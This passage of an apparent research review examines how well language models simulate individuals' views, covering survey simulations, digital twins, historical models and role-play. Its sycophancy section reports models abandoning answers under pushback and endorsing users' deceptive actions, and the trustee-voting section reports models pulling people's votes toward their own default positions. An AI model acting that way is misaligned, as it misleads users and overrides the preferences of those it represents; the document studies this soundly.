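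Mixtures of the two fall in between. So a predictor can do better than the person's own earlier answers, as long as it knows her well enough to tell when an answer was out of character.

A retest also helps to interpret the 15 changes in the earlier example. Suppose the person would have answered 10 of the 100 questions differently after only a week. If those were occasional slips spread evenly over all the questions, only about 6 of her settled views changed during the year:

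(0.90 − 0.85) / (2 × 0.90 − 1) ≈ 0.06

To measure the effect of reflection, researchers therefore need either a second answer from before the reflection starts or a comparison group that doesn't reflect.

A person can be settled on one question and waver on another within the same topic. In his interview, Jackson says he is firmly a physicalist, but he jokes that on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays he thinks colour is an illusion and on other days he thinks it is a complicated pattern of similarities between surfaces. A predictor could be almost certain that he would endorse physicalism, but not which view of colour he would give.

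Patients' own answers vary too. In a 2014 review, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that in most studies more than 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same. If the figure were 75%, and all the inconsistency came from wavering, even the best possible predictor would be right only 75% to 85% of the time. The relatives' 68% is considerably closer to that limit than to 100%.

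## How well AI systems reproduce views a person already holds

Relatives who guess a patient's wishes have often known the patient for decades, while a language model has only what it learned in training and the text it is given. Researchers test both in much the same way, by comparing their predictions with people's answers. Those answers are stated views, so a high score doesn't prove that a system can predict considered views. But a low score is a bad sign, because a system that is wrong about what someone thinks now will probably also be wrong about what they would think after reflection.

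### An imitation of Daniel Dennett

In March 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser ran an early test, reported in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, who supplied the texts himself. Dennett wrote short answers to ten questions, including what a self is and whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. The researchers then gave the model the same questions. For each question, they kept four answers of similar length, without choosing the better ones.

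Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers predicted that experts on his work would be right at least 80% of the time, but the 25 experts who took part were right 51% of the time. Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog did almost as well, at 48%. Paid participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were right 24% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

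Even the experts' 51% average may overstate how well they recognized Dennett's thinking. Two of the questions were about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames, and some participants noticed. The experts got those two questions right 80% and 76% of the time, and averaged 44% on the other eight.

The experiment showed that the model could sound like Dennett. It didn't measure how often the model stated his position, because readers can recognize an author by his jokes, or a machine by its clumsy writing, without considering whether the view is Dennett's. For example, Dennett's answer about robots ended with a joke recommending the old-fashioned method of having a baby.

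Only 5 of the 25 experts picked Dennett's own answer, in which he said that today's smart machines lack beliefs because they can't act on them. Eleven picked a machine-generated answer that some existing robots do have beliefs, and were scored as wrong. But that answer may have been closer to Dennett's position than his own was. Some of his early work seems to invite us to attribute beliefs to machines quite freely. He also later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, to which we can attribute beliefs about the board.

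The model's answers also contradicted one another. One of the four answers about robots said that robots with beliefs already existed, while another said that building one would be very difficult and that the speaker didn't know of anybody working on it. Someone who asked the model only once couldn't have told whether the answer they got matched Dennett's view.

The most popular answer to the question about free will also came from the machine. The answer was that the question is huge and complex and that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Many philosophers could have written this, and it leaves open whether we have free will. Such a vague answer is hard to tell apart from the philosopher's own, but it is useless for predicting what the philosopher thinks about free will.

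Some of the model's answers sounded philosophical but were nothing like Dennett's views. One was that chimpanzees very probably can't suffer, and it compared treating animals humanely with treating a stone well. The experts gave it an average rating of 1.2 on a scale where 1 means "not at all like what Dennett might say". They gave the same average rating to an answer that called consciousness one of the universe's "great unmeasured forces". The paid participants, who were asked how much that answer resembled the words of a real philosopher, gave it 3.6. Readers who don't know an author's work are the most likely to ask a chatbot what the author thought, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that these readers may mistake such output for the author's views.

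### Philosophers known only by their profiles

Multiple-choice questions remove style from the comparison. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had language models answer 100 PhilPapers survey questions in place of 277 professional philosophers, whose own answers to survey questions appear on their online profiles. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B), and a version of Llama they had fine-tuned.

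The models were given each philosopher's workplace, where and when the philosopher got a doctorate, and up to five areas of specialization and eight of interest. They were not given the philosopher's name or writings. The study tests what a model can infer from a short CV. It doesn't measure how well a system trained on an author's books, like the imitation Dennett, would answer the survey.

Shi and Haupt coded each answer from 0 for rejecting a view to 1 for accepting it, then measured how much the philosophers disagreed on each question by calculating the variance of their answers. The variance averaged 0.062 among the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the simulated ones, so it was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high among the real philosophers. On ten of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it simulated.

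The models also stereotyped specialists, exaggerating some of the real differences between them and other philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among the simulated philosophers, the average gap was 69 points. Other differences were not exaggerated in this way. For example, GPT-5.1 reproduced well the difference in belief in God, which is far more common among specialists in the philosophy of religion (78%) than among other philosophers.

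Some of the patterns may not exist at all. Four of the models made specialists in the philosophy of biology about 43 points more likely to hold the "biological view" of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism. The 2020 survey found no significant difference, and perhaps the models connected the two only because the word "biology" resembles "biological". (The 277 philosophers are little help in settling this, since fewer than five of them had the relevant specialization. The survey covered 1,785.)

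The models' errors were largest in the philosophy of religion, averaging 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and smallest in the philosophy of science, at 0.19. Questions about immortality (0.49), arguments for theism (0.45), politics (0.44) and capital punishment (0.40) were among the hardest to predict. Shi and Haupt suggest that people answer such questions from personal convictions and values, which a professional profile doesn't reveal.

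That is plausible, but philosophers also disagree more about some of these questions, so any guess will tend to be further off. The variance on arguments for theism was 0.17, so guessing the average answer for every philosopher would have given a typical error of about 0.41 (the square root of 0.17), slightly smaller than the models' error of 0.45. The models also differed a lot. In the philosophy of religion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 0.19 and Llama had an error of 0.69. Claude did much worse in logic, with an error of 0.41, so religion isn't necessarily harder for every language model.

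Fine-tuning had mixed effects. Shi and Haupt trained Llama on 3,434 examples to prefer philosophers' real answers over the opposite answers. Its error in the philosophy of religion fell from 0.69 to 0.32, and the strength of the connections between its answers became more realistic. But the simulated philosophers became more alike. The variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions they all gave the same answer.

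#### Simulated physicists

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They simulated 535 respondents to a survey about scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is. The respondents, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science, had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The average ratings of the real and simulated groups differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers.

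But a simulation can get a group's average right while getting everyone in it wrong. If half a group answers 0 and half answers 100, a simulation in which everyone answers 50 has a perfect average. A milder version of this happened here. Real people's ratings often covered the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the simulated ratings tended to cluster around a central value. The spread of the simulated ratings, measured by standard deviation, was about 15 points smaller for physicists and 12 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that matches between individuals can be limited. The philosophers' prompts also included the position each of them had chosen in the debate, which revealed part of the answer.

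### Why simulated people are too alike

A predictor's best guesses can vary less than the views it is predicting. Suppose ten philosophers have identical profiles, and seven of them accept some view. If that is all we know, the best guess for each of them is that they accept it. We will be right about seven of the ten, but our predictions will show no disagreement. We could restore the disagreement by predicting acceptance at random 70% of the time, but then we could expect to be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

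More generally, the variance in people's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within profiles

A predictor that gives everyone the average answer for their profile keeps the differences between profiles but loses the differences among people who share one. This should happen with any method that works from limited information. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this loss of variation on a Taiwanese election survey, where it compared three language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. The random forest's predictions were 0.72 times as spread out as the real answers, and the language models' were 0.67 to 0.85 times.

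So low variance alone is a weak criticism of language models. But they also exaggerate the differences between profiles, as Shi and Haupt found with specialists. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured both effects by simulating 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models received a profile of each person, including their country and personal values, and answered 15 questions about the person's attitudes.

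The profiles explained 19% of the variance in the real answers, so a predictor that gave everyone the correct average for their profile would have produced 19% of the human variance. In the two language models' predictions, the variance due to profiles was 62% and 47% of the human variance, about three times and two and a half times the correct amount. The models predicted answers as if a profile nearly determined a person's views, which made people with different profiles seem too different and people with the same profile too similar.

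The models were also not especially good at guessing the average for a profile. The researchers' estimate of that average had a correlation of 0.44 with what individuals said, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The language models' correlations were only 0.28 and 0.26.

Asking a model the same question several times doesn't solve this. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the human variation that profiles leave unexplained. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) proposes that a model can describe reasonably well how a group's answers are distributed, but its own separate answers don't follow that distribution. If that is right, it is better to ask the model what share of people with a given profile would accept a view than to have it answer as each of them in turn.

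Simulations are especially likely to leave out minority opinions on moral questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated people with respondents to the World Values Survey in Singapore and found that the simulated answers varied too little on every question. On seven questions about ethical norms and one about immigration, everyone in the simulated samples gave the same answer. The exception was homosexuality, where the simulated answers had about two thirds of the real variance. Singaporeans' disagreement about homosexuality is well known, so perhaps the models reproduce a disagreement only when people have written a lot about it.

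People usually ask about a thinker like Madison or Dennett because he thought differently from others with similar careers. A model that answers from a profile has no information about those differences. This is a problem even though low variance matters less for predicting one thinker's opinion than for replacing a survey.

### What more information about a person adds

A few extra demographic details about a person don't seem to be enough to improve a model's predictions of their views. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using two open models and more than 70,000 answers by Americans to the World Values Survey. Describing the respondent didn't clearly improve the predictions overall, and in many cases it made them significantly worse.

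Longer accounts of a person help more. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. The first version of the study, from 2024, reported a normalized accuracy of 85%, which is higher than the raw share of matching answers because the researchers divided that share by how often participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

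The researchers have since revised the study and rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of late 2026. The revised version gives the plain percentages for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers that match the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
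| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics were barely more useful than the baseline of guessing the most common answer for everyone. Adding the interview raised accuracy by nine points. With both the interview and the survey answers, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the person's own consistency. Normalizing the results would raise 72.8% to 92%, but it would also raise the baseline to 75%.

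On the same measure, a model given only the interview now scores 87%, slightly better than the 85% reported in 2024, although language models have become much better at other tasks since then. The comparison is rough because the two scores may not cover exactly the same questions. The small gain suggests that what people say in two hours limits accuracy more than the model's ability does.

The improvement came mostly from what people said, and their wording added very little. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's turns of phrase, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy to 67.1%. In the interviews, people stated their answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring their answers to roughly another four in ten. For instance, someone who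 mentions studying full time probably doesn't have a boss.

The interview and survey answers also made the simulations more individual. Using demographics alone, the model matched the person 61% of the time and a generic simulation, of no particular person, 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. Simulations based on interviews and surveys predicted these choices no better than simulations based on demographics did, and no better than guessing the average choice. Perhaps what people say about themselves in an interview is a poor guide to how generous they are when it costs them money.

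#### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person, built from that person's own answers and used to answer new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a large dataset for building these twins, in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Twins built from it were about 72% accurate, or 88% after normalization.

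*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared digital twins with simpler predictors and found less encouraging results. Twins given a person's full data had an average accuracy of 0.748, while simulations given only demographics had 0.746, which is not a significant difference. Random answers scored 0.629. This measure of accuracy is generous because it gives partial credit for being close on a scale. If people's true answers were spread evenly along the scale, always choosing the lowest point would score 0.5. The full data did improve the correlation between twins' and people's answers, but it was still only about 0.2.

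Rich data helped a lot in Park's study and little here, probably because the new questions in Park's study were more like the old ones. Park's participants had discussed politics, religion and family, or answered survey questions about them, before the model predicted their answers to other questions on similar topics. The twins were tested on questions less like the ones in their data. Park's results fit this explanation, since the interviews and surveys improved predictions of attitudes but not of behavior in economic games.

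#### From known opinions to unknown ones

The Taiwanese study tests this sort of inference more directly. Ku and colleagues gave each model a respondent's demographics and 28 of their answers, along with the overall distribution of answers to 14 other questions, and had it predict the respondent's answers to those 14. Choosing the most common answer was right 47% of the time. The best language model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for gpt-oss 120B and 48% for Gemma3 27B. The random forest was right 58% of the time.

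Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. The language models were right 67% of the time about which party a respondent thought would best improve welfare, because people's answers to that question largely follow their party loyalties. The models were right 23% of the time about where respondents placed themselves between independence and unification with China, while the random forest was right 56% of the time. The eleven possible answers to that question made an exact match harder, but they don't explain why the random forest did so much better.

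The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the random forest learned from about 960 other people who had answered the same questions. A researcher with that kind of data should probably use the random forest. But nobody can survey Madison's contemporaries about modern rifles, so for a dead thinker like him, a language model or a human reader may be the only predictor available, and its accuracy may be closer to the 52% than to the 58%.

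### Opinions that fit together too well

Besides getting individual answers wrong, simulated people differ from real people in how their answers fit together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. The simulated people's opinions constrained one another much more tightly, so it is easier to guess the rest of a simulated person's opinions from one of them than it is for a real person.

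Other studies found the same thing with different measures. Park and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers lies along a single dimension, such as a left-right scale. The share was 14% for the participants, 43% for simulations based on demographics, and 24% for simulations based on interviews and survey answers. Suchecki and Florès estimated that real people's answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and simulated answers along only about five. Shi and Haupt found a smaller difference in the same direction for philosophers.

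Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also reported that their simulated physicists and philosophers were more coherent than the real ones, but their evidence is weaker. They gave a high coherence score to anyone whose support for realism varied little from one statement to the next, so someone who answered 50 to everything would get a perfect score. Their simulated respondents tended to avoid the ends of the scale, which may have raised their scores.

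Newer models don't reliably do better on these measures. In Park's study, simulations based on demographics lost a lot of variance with Claude Opus 5.5 but little with the much older GPT-4o. In Shi and Haupt's study, GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-4o at preserving the connections between philosophers' answers. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Dennett experiment or the simulated-philosopher studies with models from late 2026.

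#### Why tidiness is a problem for predicting reflection

If simulated people were a little too consistent, it would matter a great deal for predicting considered views, though not much for many other uses. On Rawls's account, reflection begins when someone notices that their judgments and principles conflict, so a simulation that leaves out the conflict also leaves out the person's reason to change their mind.

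Harriet Lisle's conflict, for instance, was that she would confine a healthy sailor but not a healthy weaver who posed the same risk. Suppose we describe her to a language model as a writer on public health who favours long quarantines. Such a person may typically think the town should confine the weaver too. A simulated Lisle who thinks so has no conflict to resolve, so we would predict that she will keep all her views, although the real Lisle has to give up at least one of hers.

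A simulation can match a group's average answer to every question and still understate how many people hold conflicting beliefs. Suppose two beliefs conflict, and 60% of a group hold the first while 50% hold the second. If people hold the two beliefs independently, 30% of the group will hold both (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3) and have a conflict to resolve on reflection. If a simulation keeps the same totals but has as few people as possible hold both beliefs, only 10% will (60% + 50% − 100%). The simulation would then miss two thirds of the people with a conflict, and a comparison of averages wouldn't detect the error.

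The experiments measured whether opinions go together across a group, whereas this argument concerns whether one person's opinions contradict each other. An unusual combination of views can be consistent, such as being a philosopher of religion and not believing in God. A simulation could therefore lose many unusual combinations while keeping most of the real contradictions, though that would be surprising.

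Researchers could check whether simulations reproduce a person's contradictions by finding survey respondents whose answers conflict and counting how many of their simulations show the same conflict. Until somebody does, anyone simulating a thinker's reflection would be wise to find the contradictions in the thinker's writings and give them to the model explicitly.

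## How well AI systems predict views a person has not yet reached

Researchers can immediately check a prediction about a view the person already holds, but they may have to wait years to check one about what the person will think after reflection. One early attempt shortened the wait by studying reflection that lasts only minutes.

### Slow answers from quick ones

In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans defined a slow judgment as one that takes a long time because the person reasons in steps, runs experiments or consults experts. Quick judgments, such as clicks on recommended videos, are easy to collect, but a single slow one, such as a judge's verdict, can take hours of work. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) hoped to make up for the shortage of slow judgments by also training algorithms on quick ones.

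Their participants judged, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or whether Mitt Romney was telling the truth when he said he had slowed the growth of government as governor. FHI, the Oxford institute where Evans worked, reported that people gave better answers when they had more time. The methods the researchers tried included collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to recommend films. When two people give similar quick answers, one person's slow answer can help predict the other's.

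The project didn't produce a convincing predictor. Evans and colleagues conceded that their dataset had serious limitations, and in the subtitle of their slides *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* they joked about how to spend a million dollars and "get no conference paper out of it". Ought, the research organization that ran the project with them, lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

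Even success would not have shown that a system can predict a person's considered moral views. The questions about whales and politicians have right answers, and people got closer to them with more time. A system could therefore have predicted many slow judgments from facts such as the weight of a blue whale, without any information about the people who made them. A moral question may have no agreed answer, so a system that does the same there replaces the person's answer with its own.

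*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies moral change over much longer periods. The team gathered texts from nine centuries, beginning with the thirteenth, and further trained a copy of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's texts. One task they set for algorithms is to predict a later century's values from those of earlier ones. But these are the values of whole societies, which can change without anybody changing their mind, as new generations replace old ones. Almost nobody who had an opinion about slavery in 1850, for example, had been alive in 1750. Llama 3 had also learned from a great deal of modern text before it was trained on the historical texts, so even the thirteenth-century model may contain information about later values.

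In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on an incapacitated patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and asking it which treatment the patient would choose. Unlike predictors based on similar patients, this one would use information about how the patient differs from them. However, emails the patient wrote while healthy contain only views the patient had already stated.

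A good test of the proposal would follow people who fall ill but can still decide for themselves. The model would read only what they wrote before the illness, and researchers would compare its prediction with the choice each patient made after hearing the prognosis. Using answers to a form about hypothetical illnesses instead would repeat the weakness of the studies of relatives' guesses. Many patients will never have written about ventilators or feeding tubes. The model will still give an answer for them, so it matters what that answer is based on.

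### When a model judges someone's interests

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes its terms from an old argument about political representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is good for them, a practice Edmund Burke defended in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol.

GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four language models then voted on each person's behalf on 15 policy proposals, and on a reversed version of each one. Experts disagree about ten of the proposals, such as raising the minimum wage, and broadly agree about the other five, such as keeping fluoride in drinking water. Each model voted in two ways:

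- As a delegate, it predicted how the person would vote.
- As a trustee, it rated from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be if the proposal passed and if it failed. In one version it gave a short-term and a long-term rating, and in another it rated six successive five-year periods. The researchers weighted the ratings, added them up, and cast the person's vote for the option with the higher total.

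They also asked each model, without any biography, whether it supported the proposal. This gave them the model's default position.

One biography describes Maria, a Republican manager at an arts organization who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because it conflicted with her politics. As her trustee, it rated her short-term and long-term welfare at 55 and 70 if the proposal passed, and at 75 and 50 if it failed. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to the long term, the totals are

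proposal passes: 55(1 − *w*) + 70*w* = 55 + 15*w*

proposal fails: 75(1 − *w*) + 50*w* = 75 − 25*w*

These are equal when *w* is 0.5. When the long term gets more than half the weight, Maria votes for universal healthcare, which was also Claude's default position.

The same thing happened with many other biographies. The table shows how often votes on the contested proposals matched the model's default.

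| Votes | As delegate | As trustee, favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| For Republicans, all models | 19% | 62% |
| For independents, all models | 78% | 81% |
| For Democrats, all models | 92% | 86% |

Judging people's long-term interests pulled the votes towards the models' own default positions, with the largest shift in votes cast on behalf of Republicans. For people earning under $50,000, agreement with the defaults rose from 54% to 76%. Votes on behalf of Democrats moved slightly away from the defaults, so the models weren't simply copying their defaults onto everyone.

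Fulay and colleagues can't test whether the models' trustee votes were right, such as whether a government pension would really be good for a poor Republican who opposes it, because the voters are imaginary and have no interests. On the five proposals where experts agree, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts' positions. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' default positions matched the experts' in 39 of the 40 answers that the paper prints for these proposals, so the improvement on carbon and the bias on pensions could both be shifts towards the models' defaults.

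The reversed proposals suggest another cause, at least in one of the smaller models, which is a tendency to vote for nearly any proposal. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini always voted to allow genetically modified food, but when the proposal was reversed, it voted 97% of the time to keep such food out. These votes don't reflect a judgement about anyone's interests, or even a consistent view. Claude Sonnet was far more consistent on this question, so the tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

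Neither role is quite a prediction of a considered view. Nobody asked the models what Maria would conclude if she studied healthcare for a month. She might accept that universal healthcare would leave her better off and still vote against it on principle. But a system that tries to predict her conclusion faces a similar gap between her biography and the answer, and these results suggest what may fill it. (All four models are now old, so the pull may be stronger or weaker in current ones.)

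### Anachronism

Past thinkers lived in a different time from the people who wrote most of a model's training text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a modern model can write in the style of an earlier period. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. A separate model they had trained to guess when a text was written dated most of the real passages to the early twentieth century and most of GPT-4o's continuations to the twenty-first. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples didn't help, but fine-tuning a smaller version of it on about two thousand passages corrected the apparent dates almost completely.

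Human readers were harder to fool. For this test, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on 250 passages about subjects that people now understand differently. One such subject was beri-beri, which writers then often blamed on a fungus. Experts then tried to pick the genuine answer to a question from a set of four. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time and answers from the two ordinary models a combined 14% of the time. An earlier test, in which experts rated each answer by itself, went badly, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a plausible answer from 1914 would be.

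Newer models are much better at imitating writers from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, most by little-known authors. On questions that ask for a passage someone in a particular setting might have written, GPT-4o scored 26 and GPT-5.6 scored 72, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. When someone tells GPT-6 to write as if in 1884, a model that estimates when texts were written usually dates the result to within four years of 1884.

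Some of the remaining errors go in the opposite direction. The newest models exaggerate whatever seems unlike the present, so characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women are too pious.

Either kind of error could make a prediction about Jefferson wrong. Suppose a user shows a simulated Jefferson an excellent argument for freeing the people he enslaved. The real Jefferson received such an argument from Coles and didn't act on it. But a language model may predict that he would most likely repent, because modern texts nearly always condemn slavery and contain many stories about people who realize they were wrong. An exaggerated Jefferson might instead be too crudely racist to have told Grégoire that talent "is no measure of their rights". Underwood and colleagues tested style and plausibility, not changes of mind, so how often either error would occur is still unknown.

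### Softened villains

Training language models to be helpful and honest could make it harder for them to imitate people who are neither. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 from each of four moral levels. Other language models then listed where each performance didn't fit the character and rated how serious each mismatch was. The average scores, with higher scores meaning a better fit, were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

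The differences are smaller than the paper's title suggests. Each point of seriousness lowers a performance's score by 0.5, or by 0.6 if it belongs to the worst mistake. For dialogues of equal length, the whole gap between paragons and villains therefore equals about one extra minor mistake per character. The raters were language models too, so they might have judged villains more harshly.

The largest drop in performance came between flawed but good characters and egoists. The models had particular trouble with manipulation and deceit, and often replaced them with open aggression. This matters for simulating slaveholders because few of them resembled a villain in a novel. A prediction of what Jefferson would conclude has to account for his interest in avoiding certain conclusions. A simulation that reproduces his principles but understates his self-interest will give up slavery too easily.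 This is an inference from fictional villains in the test, such as Joffrey Baratheon, to a real planter, and it is too uncertain to quantify.

### Sycophancy

A system can also be too agreeable to its user, whoever it is simulating. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged the answers that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in response in 58.2% of all cases, moving to a correct answer in 43.5% and to a wrong one in 14.7%. Moving to a correct answer is welcome in an assistant that answers factual questions. But a simulated philosopher should change its answer only when the real one would, so either kind of change could be a mistake.

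Sycophancy extends to moral questions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Both studies tested models that weren't playing a character, and newer models may behave differently. But the fine-tuned historical personas of Sturgeon and colleagues gave up most of their period beliefs after a vague objection, which suggests that playing a character doesn't remove the problem.

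Suppose a user argues that Kant would have accepted animal rights on reflection, and an AI simulating Kant agrees. If the AI would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false (these numbers are invented), its agreement should raise the user's confidence only from 50% to about 53%. The user can test whether the AI agrees with whatever they argue by starting a new conversation and arguing the opposite. If it agrees again, neither answer is much evidence of what Kant would have accepted.

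A similar swap helps with the other distortions. The user can keep the question and the argument the same but replace Jefferson with Coles. If both repent in the same words, the system is probably not using its information about either man. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues ran a version of this check by giving GPT-5.4 the wrong setting for each question. Its score for writing suitable passages fell from 68 to 54, so it was clearly using the setting. It still scored much higher than GPT-4o did with the right setting.

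### Models that stop at a date

Prompts and fine-tuning leave a model's modern training in place, so some researchers train time-locked models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare ordinary language models to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed. Their own time-locked models, Ranke-4B, have four billion parameters each. According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, the Ranke-4B models were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Fittschen, Li and colleagues provide some evidence for the approach in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They found that models trained from scratch kept historical periods apart better than fine-tuned ones.

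*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Some later text got through the filter. An early version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the released version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

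#### How modern models got in

At this stage talkie could only continue a text. Levine and colleagues turned it into a conversation partner in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works.
2. They had it respond to artificial requests, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the responses, and trained it to produce more of the kind that Claude preferred. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
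3. They fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the second step inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this step, a smaller version wrote in listicles. For predicting considered views, habits of conversation could matter more than stray facts about the United Nations, because a simulated thinker reflects by responding to objections. Talkie learned how to respond partly from Claude, a 2026 chatbot, and if Claude favours polite concessions, talkie may have learned to make them.

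Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM, a language model with a 1913 cutoff. Every answer in its later training comes from a text of the period, and a program rejects words that don't appear in the source, apart from a short list of common ones. But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and a language model helped choose which answers to keep. The procedure also rewards answers that somebody has already written, but a thinker may need to say something new on reflection.

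Keeping later text out of a historical model's training data makes the model weaker. In *Chronologic*, talkie was better than the modern models it was compared with at recognizing which of several answers was probable for the period. But when it had to write its own answers, it scored 33, compared with 72 for GPT-5.6. Working through an argument takes ability as well as the right beliefs, so a simulated Madison who can't follow an objection won't show what Madison would have thought of it.

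#### An era is not an author

A model trained on text up to 1930 doesn't necessarily answer as if it were 1930. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura), the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking one such model, talkie, what year it was 100 times. The median answer was about 1860. One reply to a different question named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current president. Talkie's answers to questions about itself usually described a man, often in London, with a job such as physician or journalist.

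A SourceForge description of the Ranke project calls such models "aggregate witnesses" to the texts of their time. A single thinker makes up very little of the aggregate. If a prolific author left five million words, or about seven million tokens, they would be less than 0.003% of talkie's training text. Developers can fine-tune the model on the author's works, but it will tend to draw on everyone else's writing for whatever those works don't cover.

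One question in *Chronologic* shows how an AI could mistake an authentic opinion of the period for a particular person's view. It asks how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the start of Western education in India. The correct answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. Basu emphasized that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British government report, which says that Macaulay's influence was decisive, nearly the opposite of Basu's view.

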